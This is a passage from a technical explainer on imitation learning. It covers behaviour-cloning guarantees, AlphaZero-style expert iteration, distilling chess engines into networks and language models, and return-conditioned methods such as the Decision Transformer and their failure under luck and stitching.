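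The steps must also share parameters, as they do in a transformer, so that log |Π| doesn't grow with the number of steps. A student with a separate policy for each step has more to learn as the task gets longer. If each step can also earn a reward of up to 1, the student's lost return can again grow with the square of the number of steps, and DAgger can help. With the same rewards but shared parameters, R equals the number of steps, and the lost return grows only linearly.

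A demonstrator that varies its choices is harder to match. The lost return then generally shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many recordings. The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss.

Foster and colleagues prove that, under the theorem's assumptions, no interactive method can improve on cloning for every policy class, even when mistakes are easy to repair. Their experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Clones of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player lost no more of their normalized reward on long runs than on short ones. Clones trained to close brackets in the right order did get worse with length, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

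For large networks, the bound can be too loose to be useful. A model with half a billion parameters stored in 16 bits each can be in any of 2 to the power of 8 billion configurations, so log |Π| is about 5.5 billion. If the 70,000 hours of Minecraft video were 70,000 one-hour trajectories, the bound on the distance would be about 160,000, even though the distance can't exceed 2. Counting configurations is crude, and Foster and colleagues have a version for infinite classes that can give smaller numbers. Still, the theorem is stronger evidence that length alone doesn't make cloning fail than that any particular large model closely copies its demonstrators.

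### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument about a demonstrator that never varies its actions depends on the chance that the clone matches those actions exactly. It does not carry over from chess, where a player chooses from a list of moves, to driving, where the wheel can turn to any angle. A clone might always be within a hundredth of a degree of the driver's angle and never match it exactly.

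Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a clone's errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems. In their examples, disturbances shrink exponentially fast, whether nobody acts or the expert is in control. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that it acts similarly in similar states. If the clone is also smooth, with at most a fixed amount of random noise, its error in use can still exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. At that rate, the factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

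The proof constructs two systems that the recordings cannot reliably distinguish. Each has an expert whose corrections stabilize that system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth clone that imitates well therefore risks applying the wrong corrections, and each wrong correction enlarges the deviation that the next one responds to. This holds for every algorithm whose only data are recordings, even if it knows the reward.

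These are worst cases, and the walking robot, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. In simulations of a system from the proof, clones did better when they chose four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without observing the system again. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, also did better. Both methods are popular in robotics, usually because they can represent several ways of doing a task, but here they helped even though the expert used only one.

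Better data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning works if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough and the expert's corrections keep the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses demonstrations with deliberate noise, which pushes the expert off the usual path so that the data include some recoveries. With enough recoveries, the clone's error over a trajectory can stay in proportion to its error on ordinary demonstrations, without an extra factor for the trajectory's length. However, if the system may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid exponential growth in error.

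### Noisy experts

Human demonstrators make slips, and a perfect clone repeats them at the same rate. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what a learner needs to perform as well as the expert would without slips. In their model, the expert takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from some noise distribution.

Learning from recordings alone can require an amount of data that grows in proportion to (1 − η) to the power of −T. With 10% noise (η = 0.1) and 100 steps (T = 100), that factor is about 38,000. For example, if a single slip permanently leaves the intended path, only about one recording in 38,000 reaches the last step without a slip, so the recordings contain almost no examples of what the expert would have done at the end of that path.

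If the learner can act and ask the same noisy expert about the states it reaches, the requirement grows only as a power of T. Because the learner need not add slips of its own, it can stay on the intended path and collect many noisy answers at each point. The basic version of the proof assumes that the learner knows the noise. Without that knowledge, the learner needs other conditions that let it separate slips from intentions, such as an expert whose intended action never varies and noise that is not too common or too concentrated on one action.

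In one experiment, small transformers were trained to add 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and to write out the intermediate steps. The teacher made an error with probability 0.2 at each token, and after its first error it produced only random tokens. Cloning its output failed completely, and so did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries. A variant in which the student always wrote its most likely token while gathering feedback reached perfect accuracy. When the teacher made no errors, plain cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

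### Matching the return without matching the behaviour

Interaction can also help when the student is too small to copy the expert. Suppose an expert has a complicated habit for choosing among equally good actions. Cloning and DAgger both train the student to copy the habit, although it doesn't affect the return.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that an interactive learner can achieve a return close to the expert's as long as it can represent the expert's action values, which are the returns expected from each action if the expert makes every later choice. The learner never observes these values or the rewards. At each step of the task, their algorithm collects states that the learner reaches and asks for the expert's action in each. It finds the candidate value function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's, moves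 the learner toward the actions that this function rates highly, and repeats. The true value function is one of the candidates, so when no candidate gives the expert much of an advantage, the learner's return is close to the expert's.

This approach does not work from recordings alone. Viano and colleagues prove that if the learner can represent only the expert's values, the number of recordings it needs can grow with the number of states, even in a two-step task. A learner that ignores the expert's usual actions may reach states the expert never reaches, and it then needs someone it can ask about those states.

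They tested this on four simple control tasks, with an expert network 64 units wide. Cloning and DAgger did well when the student was as wide as the expert, but got worse as the student narrowed. The new method still performed well with a student only two units wide. In a separate artificial task, the new method quickly matched the expert's return, but its distance from the expert's trajectories did not fall.

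### States the demonstrator avoided

Cloning offers the opposite guarantee. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, a low one-step loss means that the student's trajectories are distributed much like the demonstrator's, whatever the reward is. The probability that the student goes somewhere the demonstrator never goes is therefore at most the squared Hellinger distance, which was 0.0034 in the example with 10,000 recordings.

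The bound does not limit what happens once the kart reaches a state the expert never visited. Two policies can agree everywhere the expert drives but differ at the edge of the track, where one steers back and the other steers off. They have the same loss on the expert's laps, and more of those laps would not distinguish them. The difference will rarely matter as long as the kart starts where the expert started and nothing disturbs it. If a collision pushes the kart to the edge, the bound no longer applies, and only the first policy recovers.

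## Search outputs: AlphaZero, expert iteration and chess without search

A search program has two advantages over a human demonstrator. It can recommend a move in any position, including those a student reaches through its own mistakes, and it gets stronger when a better student guides it. DeepMind used both advantages in AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from its rules alone, and in AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

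### One position, one round

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to explore continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a search that builds up a tree of positions by repeating a short procedure, called a simulation:

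1. Start at the current position and follow moves through the tree. At each position, choose the move with the highest total of average value so far and exploration bonus.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and let the network evaluate it.
3. Go back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value.

The bonus for move a is

c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

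where P(a) is the network's probability for the move and c sets how much the search explores. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions, which evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game.

Suppose White can capture an undefended rook, sacrifice the queen to force checkmate, or make a quiet pawn move. The network gives these moves probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. After 100 simulations, 90 of them through the capture and none through the sacrifice, the bonus is 0.09c for the capture and 0.5c for the sacrifice. As this difference grows, the search eventually tries the sacrifice. The first positions it reaches look bad because White has lost a queen, but later simulations reach checkmate, which counts as a win under the rules. The sacrifice's average value rises, and most of the remaining simulations go to it.

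AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. With that number, the visits might end up like this:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the rook | 0.80 | 400 | 0.25 |
| Sacrifice the queen | 0.05 | 1,120 | 0.70 |
| Pawn move | 0.15 | 80 | 0.05 |

The program picks its move according to the visit counts, runs a new search on the next turn, and continues until the game ends. It stores every position with the visit proportions π and the final result z. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities p and its predicted result v to reduce

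(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is the policy loss, a cross-entropy. In the example it starts at 2.25, and an exact copy of the search's proportions would bring it down to 0.75, their entropy. If the network predicted a result of 0.3 and White won, the first term is 0.49.

### Why repetition helps

The policy loss covers a single position and does not depend on who won. If White had blundered later and lost, the network would still learn to give the sacrifice a probability of 0.70. Game results influence move choice only through the value estimates, which later searches use.

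In the next round, the network gives the sacrifice a higher probability in similar positions. The search reaches it sooner and has more simulations left for the moves that follow. The value estimates are better too, so the search can evaluate a position without following it to the end of the game. The new targets therefore tend to be better than the old ones, although the loss has the same form.

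A small game shows how foresight can build up this way. At each of five steps, the player either takes 1 point, which ends the game, or waits. A player who waits all five times receives 10 points. At first, the student always takes the point. The planner looks one move ahead, assumes the student will play from there, and takes the point if both moves are equally good.

- In round 1, the planner waits at step 5, because the 10 points are one move away. At step 4, waiting leads to a position where the student would get 1 point, so the planner takes the point. The student copies both choices.
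- In round 2, the student's position at step 5 is worth 10, so the planner also waits at step 4.
- By round 5, the planner waits at every step, and its copy earns 10 points.

The planner never looked more than one move ahead, and the student only copied it. A student that stopped training after round 1 would still take the point at the start. The example requires training games that reach the later steps, but a student that takes the point immediately never sees those steps. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so the search may try any move.

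This alternation between estimating a policy's values and choosing better actions is known as policy iteration. With exact values and exact copies, it never makes the policy worse:

new policy's return − old policy's return = expected sum over k of γᵏ A(sₖ, aₖ)

Here A is the advantage under the old policy, and the states and actions come from the new policy. The proof uses the same cancellation as the formula for an optimal planner, with the old policy's values in place of V*. If the planner always picks an action whose advantage is zero or more, no term in the sum is negative.

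Real networks have errors in both the values and the copy, so this guarantee no longer holds. The program also plays against itself, and improving against one opponent does not always mean improving against others. To guard against setbacks, AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only if the new one won more than 55% of 400 games against the current one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero dropped this test and improved without it.

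After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. DeepMind trained the same type of network on human experts' moves, and it predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero played better within 24 hours of training. In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors. In a 100-game match against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

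The network never played as well alone as it did with search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, a larger AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a similar gap for a chess program built on a small budget, which scored 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move and 1,658 with none. The loop can continue despite this gap because each copy only has to be good enough to improve the next search.

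### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and described it in general terms as expert iteration. A slow "expert" plans one position at a time. A fast "apprentice" learns to imitate it and generalizes to other positions. The apprentice then becomes part of a new expert, and the process repeats. The expert is usually a tree search, but a simpler procedure, such as keeping the best of the apprentice's own attempts, also works if it improves on the apprentice.

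In each round, the apprentice can improve only by as much as the expert is better than it. How close it gets to that limit depends on how well it copies the expert. If the expert never improves, the version of expert iteration that keeps all earlier data is the same as DAgger, in which a fixed expert labels the states the learner visits.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They started with a search that used 10,000 simulations per move and no neural network. A network trained on this search's visit proportions was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on its chosen moves, although both predicted those moves almost equally well. Visit proportions show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training can focus on the choices that matter more.

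After three more batches of data from positions that the network itself had reached, it won 87 of 162 games against the search it was copying, about what one would expect from a very good copy. The researchers then used the network to guide the search, which won 97% of its games against the original version. Doubling the original's number of simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%.

With more rounds, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts, even though the apprentices played without search. The final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. The board was 9 by 9, smaller than in most tournaments. Expert iteration also learned faster than a standard reinforcement learning method that started from the same network but didn't use search.

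### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained a model to copy Stockfish in a single round, on a much larger scale. For their main experiments, Stockfish produced 15.3 billion move values, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine. The model, with up to 270 million parameters, learned to predict these values. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without examining any continuation.

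| Player | Rating against other programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2,054 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million parameters | 2,156 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, with the same time limit as for the labels | 2,713 | 99.8% |

The largest student reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level on the site where it played. Its teacher had a lower rating, 2,713, but earned it against programs. Against programs, the student was rated over 400 points below the teacher.

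Memorization cannot explain this level of play, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. But the student's knowledge has limits. Ruoss and colleagues found that the smallest model's rating fell from 2,054 to 1,539 in a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

Chess masters who examined the largest student's games found that it often sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage, sometimes incorrectly. Most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder. In one game it took a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop after a pawn move trapped it. A search of only a few moves would normally catch such a mistake, but the student relies on its value estimates, so one bad estimate can lose the game.

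The labels caused another weakness. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded the chance of winning as 100%, whether mate was three moves away or thirty. The student could therefore start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and never finish the game. A discount factor below 1 would have given faster mates a higher value. The researchers instead let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked completely winning, so the published player got some help from search.

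The type of label also mattered. With small models and equal amounts of data, students that learned values were about 250 points stronger than one that learned only Stockfish's best move. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the best move alone leaves out too much about the alternatives, an explanation that fits the results in Hex.

Giving Stockfish ten times as long to produce each label made it a stronger teacher but hardly changed a small student's puzzle score. At that size, the student's own limitations seem to have mattered more than the teacher's. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, so its look-ahead may reach further than the next move or two.

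### A fixed teacher and an improving one

Ruoss and colleagues point out a safety advantage of their method. It needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a student much better than that teacher, so it should not suddenly introduce unknown capabilities. A student may average out some of its teacher's random errors, but it inherits the consistent ones.

This argument depends on the teacher staying fixed. AlphaGo Zero also learned by matching the output of a search one position at a time, yet it came to prefer corner sequences that human players had not known. Unlike a fixed teacher, its search improved after each round, and its value estimates came from the results of games. The loss for a single update is not enough to tell whether the student's ability has a ceiling, because it doesn't show whether the student helps to produce the next set of targets.

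A copy can also become part of a stronger engine without going through many rounds. Monroe and colleagues put their copy of Leela's search, a network with 191 million parameters, back into the engine. Versions of Leela with networks of this design won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

Even a network that accurately copies a search may not be the best player without search, because it can follow the search into positions that it can't handle alone. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) addressed this problem by taking a network that had copied Leela's search and training it further on games it played against itself without search. During this further training, wins and losses directly affected the probabilities of its moves.

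In about 2,000 training steps, the network's puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its accuracy on checkmates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The correct move had been the network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it originally failed, and it did not learn to solve any puzzle where it had given the correct move a probability below about 5%. Without search, the network learns only about the moves it tries, whereas a tree search can explore an unlikely move and make it the main target in a single round, as with the queen sacrifice.

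### Language models trained on search records

A language model can copy the steps of a search as well as its conclusion. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues first trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on engine evaluations from four board games. The model learned to track the board, list the legal moves and estimate their values, all as text. Its estimated chess rating was 2,923 without search and 3,209 with a tree search of 2,000 simulations, in which the model itself supplied the positions and values. Stockfish at full strength scored 3,474.

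The researchers then trained the model on search trees written out as text, with continuations up to three levels deep. The model still learned by predicting the next token, but it could now write out its own search before choosing a move. It played better when it was allowed to write a larger tree. In one position, it initially rated a losing move highest, then examined the leading options one step further and found the only winning move. It can use extra computation to correct its initial rating, unlike a student that copies only final choices.

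In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training carries over to other tasks. They trained search programs on four small board games, then kept them fixed. A converter turned each program's preferred moves, alternatives and likely replies into written explanations. The researchers trained language models on these explanations and tested the models on 15 other games and six sets of mathematics problems.

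An experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, compared ordinary imitation of the explanations with a method in which a frozen copy of the model is given the explanation and grades text written by the copy being trained. The control used the same grading method, but with moves from a simple rule-based program that did no search.

| Training | Games won | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
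| None | 15% | 24.1 |
| Imitating search records | 20% | 30.3 |
| Grading based on the rule-based program | 35% | 33.9 |
| Grading based on search records | 45% | 36.6 |

Search records gave the best results, but the control accounts for two-thirds of the improvement in games and more than three-quarters in mathematics. Some of the improvement in games may also come from learning to follow the rules and answer format, since the untrained model produced a legal move only 65% of the time. The win rates in the table are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were few test games.

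The benefit was smaller for other models. Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode turned on won 62.7% of games after training on search records, up from 53.7%, but its mathematics score barely changed. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B won 50% of games after training with either the search records or the rule-based program, up from 45%, but its mathematics score fell slightly in both cases.

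## Asking for a high score: return-conditioned policies

A search program looks ahead before each move. Far-sighted targets can also come from looking back, because the recording of a finished episode shows how well it ended. The method has three steps:

1. Label each recorded action with the return that followed it.
2. Train a model to predict the action from the state and the label.
3. In use, give the model a high return as its label and take the action it predicts.

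The loss is −log P(a | s, g), where g is the return, so this is behaviour cloning with one extra input. In the two-step game, a player either takes 1 point or waits to collect 10. Suppose the recorded players chose by tossing a coin. Waiting gets the label 10, and taking gets the label 1. A model asked for 10 therefore waits, although no recorded player planned to. All the information about later rewards comes from the label, which can't be filled in until the game is over.

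### Rewards as commands

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed treating rewards as commands of the form "get this much reward in this much time". Every stretch of a recording shows how to carry out the command to get the reward it earned in the time it took. An episode of 1,000 steps contains about half a million stretches, each of which is a training example. The program can then issue a command for more reward than it has ever earned, record what happens and train on that too.

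*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to fixed sets of recordings. On most tasks, its transformer takes the last 20 to 50 steps as input, each as three items: the return from that step (called the return-to-go), the state and the action. It learns to predict each action from the items before it. In use, someone sets the first return-to-go, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the first return-to-go is 10 and the first reward is 3, the next return-to-go is 7.

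The main comparison was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates action values from recordings and is deliberately pessimistic about actions that the recordings lack.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking robots, average of nine datasets (expert = 100) | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Breakout (professional player = 100) | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
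| Qbert (professional player = 100) | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 random episodes | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% |

In Key-to-Door, an agent passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key in the first room. The model learned a far-sighted policy from recordings of players who moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time.

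The transformer was not essential. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) used an ordinary two-layer network in *RvS* (short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning"). The network averaged 54.7 on twelve walking datasets, compared with 57.0 for the Decision Transformer.

The model does not always achieve the requested return. Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task where they varied the request. But on a dataset that mixed recordings of a mediocre walker and an expert one, Emmons and colleagues found that a request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. The network could imitate either walker but nothing in between. Emmons and colleagues had to tune the request for each task, which takes trials in the environment. The one-step loss helped little in tuning the networks. On a simulated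 kitchen task, networks with nearly identical loss on held-out recordings differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4.

### Labelling or filtering

A simpler way to use outcomes is to throw away the worse episodes and clone the rest. On Key-to-Door, cloning only the successful episodes reached 69.9%, about the same as the Decision Transformer.

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the Decision Transformer with cloning the best 10% of episodes on the walking datasets, with all the reward moved to the end of each episode. Cloning did better on seven of nine datasets and averaged 78.2 against 75.4. That gap is small next to the variation between training runs, but cloning also needed half the parameters and a third of the training time. Their explanation is that when reward comes only at the end, the return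 label does little more than mark which episodes to copy.

The label is more useful when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the available Atari recordings. On Breakout, cloning the best tenth scored 28.5, compared with 267.5 for the Decision Transformer. Bad episodes still contain information about how the game works, and filtering discards it.

### When the high scores were luck

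Suppose a player makes a single choice in a game. "Safe" always scores 4 points. "Gamble" scores 10 points one time in ten and otherwise loses 5, so it averages 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points. The recorded players chose each option equally often.

With unlimited data and the lowest possible loss, Bayes' rule gives the model's policy:

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The model starts from how often players chose the action and scales that up or down by how often the action led to the requested return. For a request of 10,

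P(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

| Requested return | Chance of gambling | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| −5 | 1 | −3.5 |

Every game that ended with 10 points was a gamble, so a model asked for 10 always gambles. It scores lower on average than the recorded players, who averaged 0.25. More data would not help, because the model has already learned the recordings perfectly. A low one-step loss guarantees that the model reproduces what players did in games that ended this well, but the person who asks for 10 wants to know what makes games end well. Filtering has the same flaw, because the best 5% of these games are all gambles.

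A request for 4 would work here, but the person asking has to know that 4 is the best return available without luck. In some games no request works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which the only returns are 0 and 1. Suppose a good action wins 90% of the time but players chose it in only 10% of games, while a bad action wins 10% of the time and players chose it in the other 90%. Each action then accounts for half of the wins (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A model asked for 1 therefore picks the good action half the time and wins 50% of its games, although it would win 90% by always picking the good action. If asked for 0, it almost always picks the bad action.

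Still, 50% is much better than the recorded players' 18%, and this kind of improvement is general when an episode can only succeed or fail. The action value is then the probability of success, so, as *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out for language models that act over many steps, conditioning on success multiplies the old policy by the action value:

new policy(a | s) = old policy(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

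Under the new policy, the average advantage in each state is the variance of Q across the old policy's actions, divided by V. A variance cannot be negative, so the policy-improvement formula used for search implies that the new policy succeeds at least as often as the old one. If each new policy plays fresh games and the model trains on them, the share of good actions rises from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then 98.8%.

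The gambling model also improved in this sense. It raised the chance of getting exactly 10 points from 5% to 10%, but it lost 5 points in the other 90% of games.

### Averaging out the luck

Schmidhuber already warned about lucky past experiences in his original report and suggested using expected rewards as commands. If chance also affects which state comes next, computing those expectations requires dynamic programming, the backward calculation of values that ordinary reinforcement learning relies on.

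Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proved that a model can reliably meet a request exactly when knowing that an episode met the request gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the player's actions. A return of 10 fails this test because every gamble won in the games that ended with 10. A model trained on those games alone would predict that gambles always win.

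Their remedy, ESPER, changes the labels:

1. A network sorts episodes into groups. Training rewards it when a group's label helps to predict the player's actions, and penalizes it when the label helps to predict what the environment does next.
2. A second network learns the average return of each group.
3. The policy trains as before, with the group's average in place of the episode's own return.

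In the example, a group of only winning gambles would reveal the outcome, so the penalty pushes winning and losing gambles into one group, labeled −3.5. The safe games are labeled 4, which is now the highest score that can be requested, and requesting it leads to the safe choice.

Paster and colleagues tested this on three tasks where the average return cannot exceed 1. The first was a gambling game with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1. The Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, while ESPER and CQL both reached 1. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles are chosen at random, the Decision Transformer averaged 0.57, CQL 0.70 and ESPER 0.81. Giving the Decision Transformer twenty times as much data made no difference.

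The third task was Connect Four against an opponent that, with 20% probability, never plays in the rightmost column. Some of the recordings came from a player that always used that column, a strategy that depends on the opponent not playing there. ESPER averaged 0.99 and CQL 0.61. The paper gives the Decision Transformer's best average as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, both well below ESPER's.

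ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment. Its first step also trains two networks with opposing objectives, which makes training sensitive to hyperparameters. Many standard benchmarks, including the Atari games and walking robots, are close to deterministic, which helps explain why the problem did not appear in the earlier papers.

### When a request is safe to make

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model can fall short of its request. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, episodes last H steps, and the model has learned the recordings perfectly. Then

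requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here ε is the largest chance, across all actions, that the reward or next state differs from what a fixed rule gives. The coverage α is the smallest share, across all starting states, of recorded episodes whose return equals the request. The request must also decrease by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.

If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero and the model achieves the requested return, provided some recorded episode did. Small amounts of chance matter more when the requested return is rare, because a larger share of the episodes that reached it may be flukes. For ten steps and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1.2 points if one episode in ten reached the request. If one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because only 10 points are available.

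Coverage also determines how much data the model needs. In one of the paper's examples, a deterministic task with only four states, the model needs on the order of 10 to the power of H/2 recorded episodes for a request to be useful, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes. Dynamic programming only needs data that includes each action in each state, because it can compute the value of a sequence that nobody recorded.

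A simulated navigation task shows the same weakness. The recordings were random walks, with a reward of 1 inside a central goal and −1 in a ring around it. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so hardly any recording had a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive total. When the reward instead rose smoothly toward the center, these models did well, though a method that learns values did better.

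The one-step loss is also a weaker guide to performance when the requested return is rare, because it averages over all the returns in the data. If only 1% of the examples have the requested return, a model can be badly wrong about them while its average loss stays low. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis of imperfect models, the bound on lost return is proportional to the square root of the loss and inversely proportional to the coverage α. For the same loss, the bound is therefore a hundred times larger at 1% coverage than at full coverage.

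### Joining two mediocre episodes

Suppose a park has a north gate, a south gate and a fountain, with treasure just past the fountain. Half of the recorded visitors from the north gate walked to the fountain and then turned into a dead end, and the other half went elsewhere. None of them reached the treasure, so their recordings all have a return of 0. All the recorded visitors from the south gate walked to the fountain and on to the treasure, for a return of 1.

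The recordings contain every step needed to get from the north gate to the treasure. A method that learns values would give the fountain a value of 1, because southern visitors went on from there to the treasure, and would then give the same value to walking to the fountain from the north gate. But a return-conditioned model has no training examples with a return of 1 from the north gate, so the data don't determine what it does there when asked for 1. If it is asked for 0, it goes to the fountain half the time and then follows the visitors who ended with 0 into the dead end. This happens because each label describes one whole continuation, and no recorded continuation from the north gate includes the treasure.

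Researchers call the missing ability "stitching", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its absence as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Including the history in the model's input can make the problem worse. If the history shows that a visitor came from the north gate, the training data contains no example of such a visitor reaching the treasure, even if someone changes the request to 1 at the fountain.

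Neural networks can generalize to requests that were not in their training data, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested stitching in simulation. The two-layer network succeeded when the usual first move in the recordings was the right one. It failed once they added recordings that started in another direction, which suggests that it had been copying the usual first move regardless of the request. The Decision Transformer failed even in the easier case. One value-learning method also struggled in the harder case.

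*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the request at every step, asking for the highest return that any recorded episode achieved from the current state. In a deterministic environment, this never earns less than the best recorded episode from the same start, because each action comes from an episode that reached the requested return, and the highest recorded return from the next state is at least what remains of it. In the park, the model is asked for 0 at the gate and 1 at the fountain, and finds the treasure half the time. A version that looks several steps ahead can find the best route that the recorded actions allow. Neither version corrects for luck, so in the gambling game the model is still asked for 10, the highest recorded return.

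Asking for a location instead of a return can also help. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and the recordings mostly contain partial routes. Emmons and colleagues' network scored 25.6 when they asked for a return and 53.5 when they gave it the goal's location, slightly above CQL's published 50.6. They suggest that locations help the network generalize across space. The comparison with CQL somewhat favours their method, since CQL had to learn where the goal was from rewards alone.

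Larger networks may narrow the gap as well. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) compares methods that learn values step by step with methods that don't. Learning values helped when the task required joining recorded paths exactly, but the advantage shrank as tasks became more complex. Larger models also joined episodes better. The tests used a simple grid world and policies conditioned on goals, so they don't show that larger networks would fix return-conditioned policies.

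### Better than expected

Some recent work on robots keeps the extra input but changes what it measures. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot model that takes camera images and instructions and outputs movements. Its extra input is a yes-or-no label for whether an action had a sufficiently high advantage. According to *ExToken* (2026), training first fits a value function to the recorded episodes, then uses it to label the actions. When the model is used, the label is set to "yes".

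In the gambling game, the recorded players average 0.25 points. Suppose an action gets a "yes" whenever its own result beats that average. Lucky gambles still get a "yes", but so do all the safe choices, which outnumber them ten to one. The model then gambles one time in eleven and averages about 3.3 points. If the advantage instead comes from a value function that averages over many gambles, it is −3.75 for every gamble. No gamble gets a "yes", and the model averages 4 points. The same advantages can also be used to weight the cloning loss, in which case the model doesn't need a request.

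Another approach keeps the recorded behaviour and changes the task it is labelled with. If a robot is told to put a cup on a shelf but leaves it on the table, the recording is still a good example of putting a cup on a table. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels a robot's failures this way while the robot practises a task it can't yet do, so the robot learns from the parts it managed.

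### Outcomes in a language model's prompt

With a language model, the outcome can go straight into the prompt. *RELACE* (2026) does this to find out which of an agent's many actions deserve credit for the result. After an episode ends, the method adds the final observation to the prompt for each earlier step. A frozen copy of the model then gives the probability of the action that the agent actually took, once with the outcome in the prompt and once without. By Bayes' rule, if the model's probabilities were exact, the ratio would be

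P(a | s, outcome) / P(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

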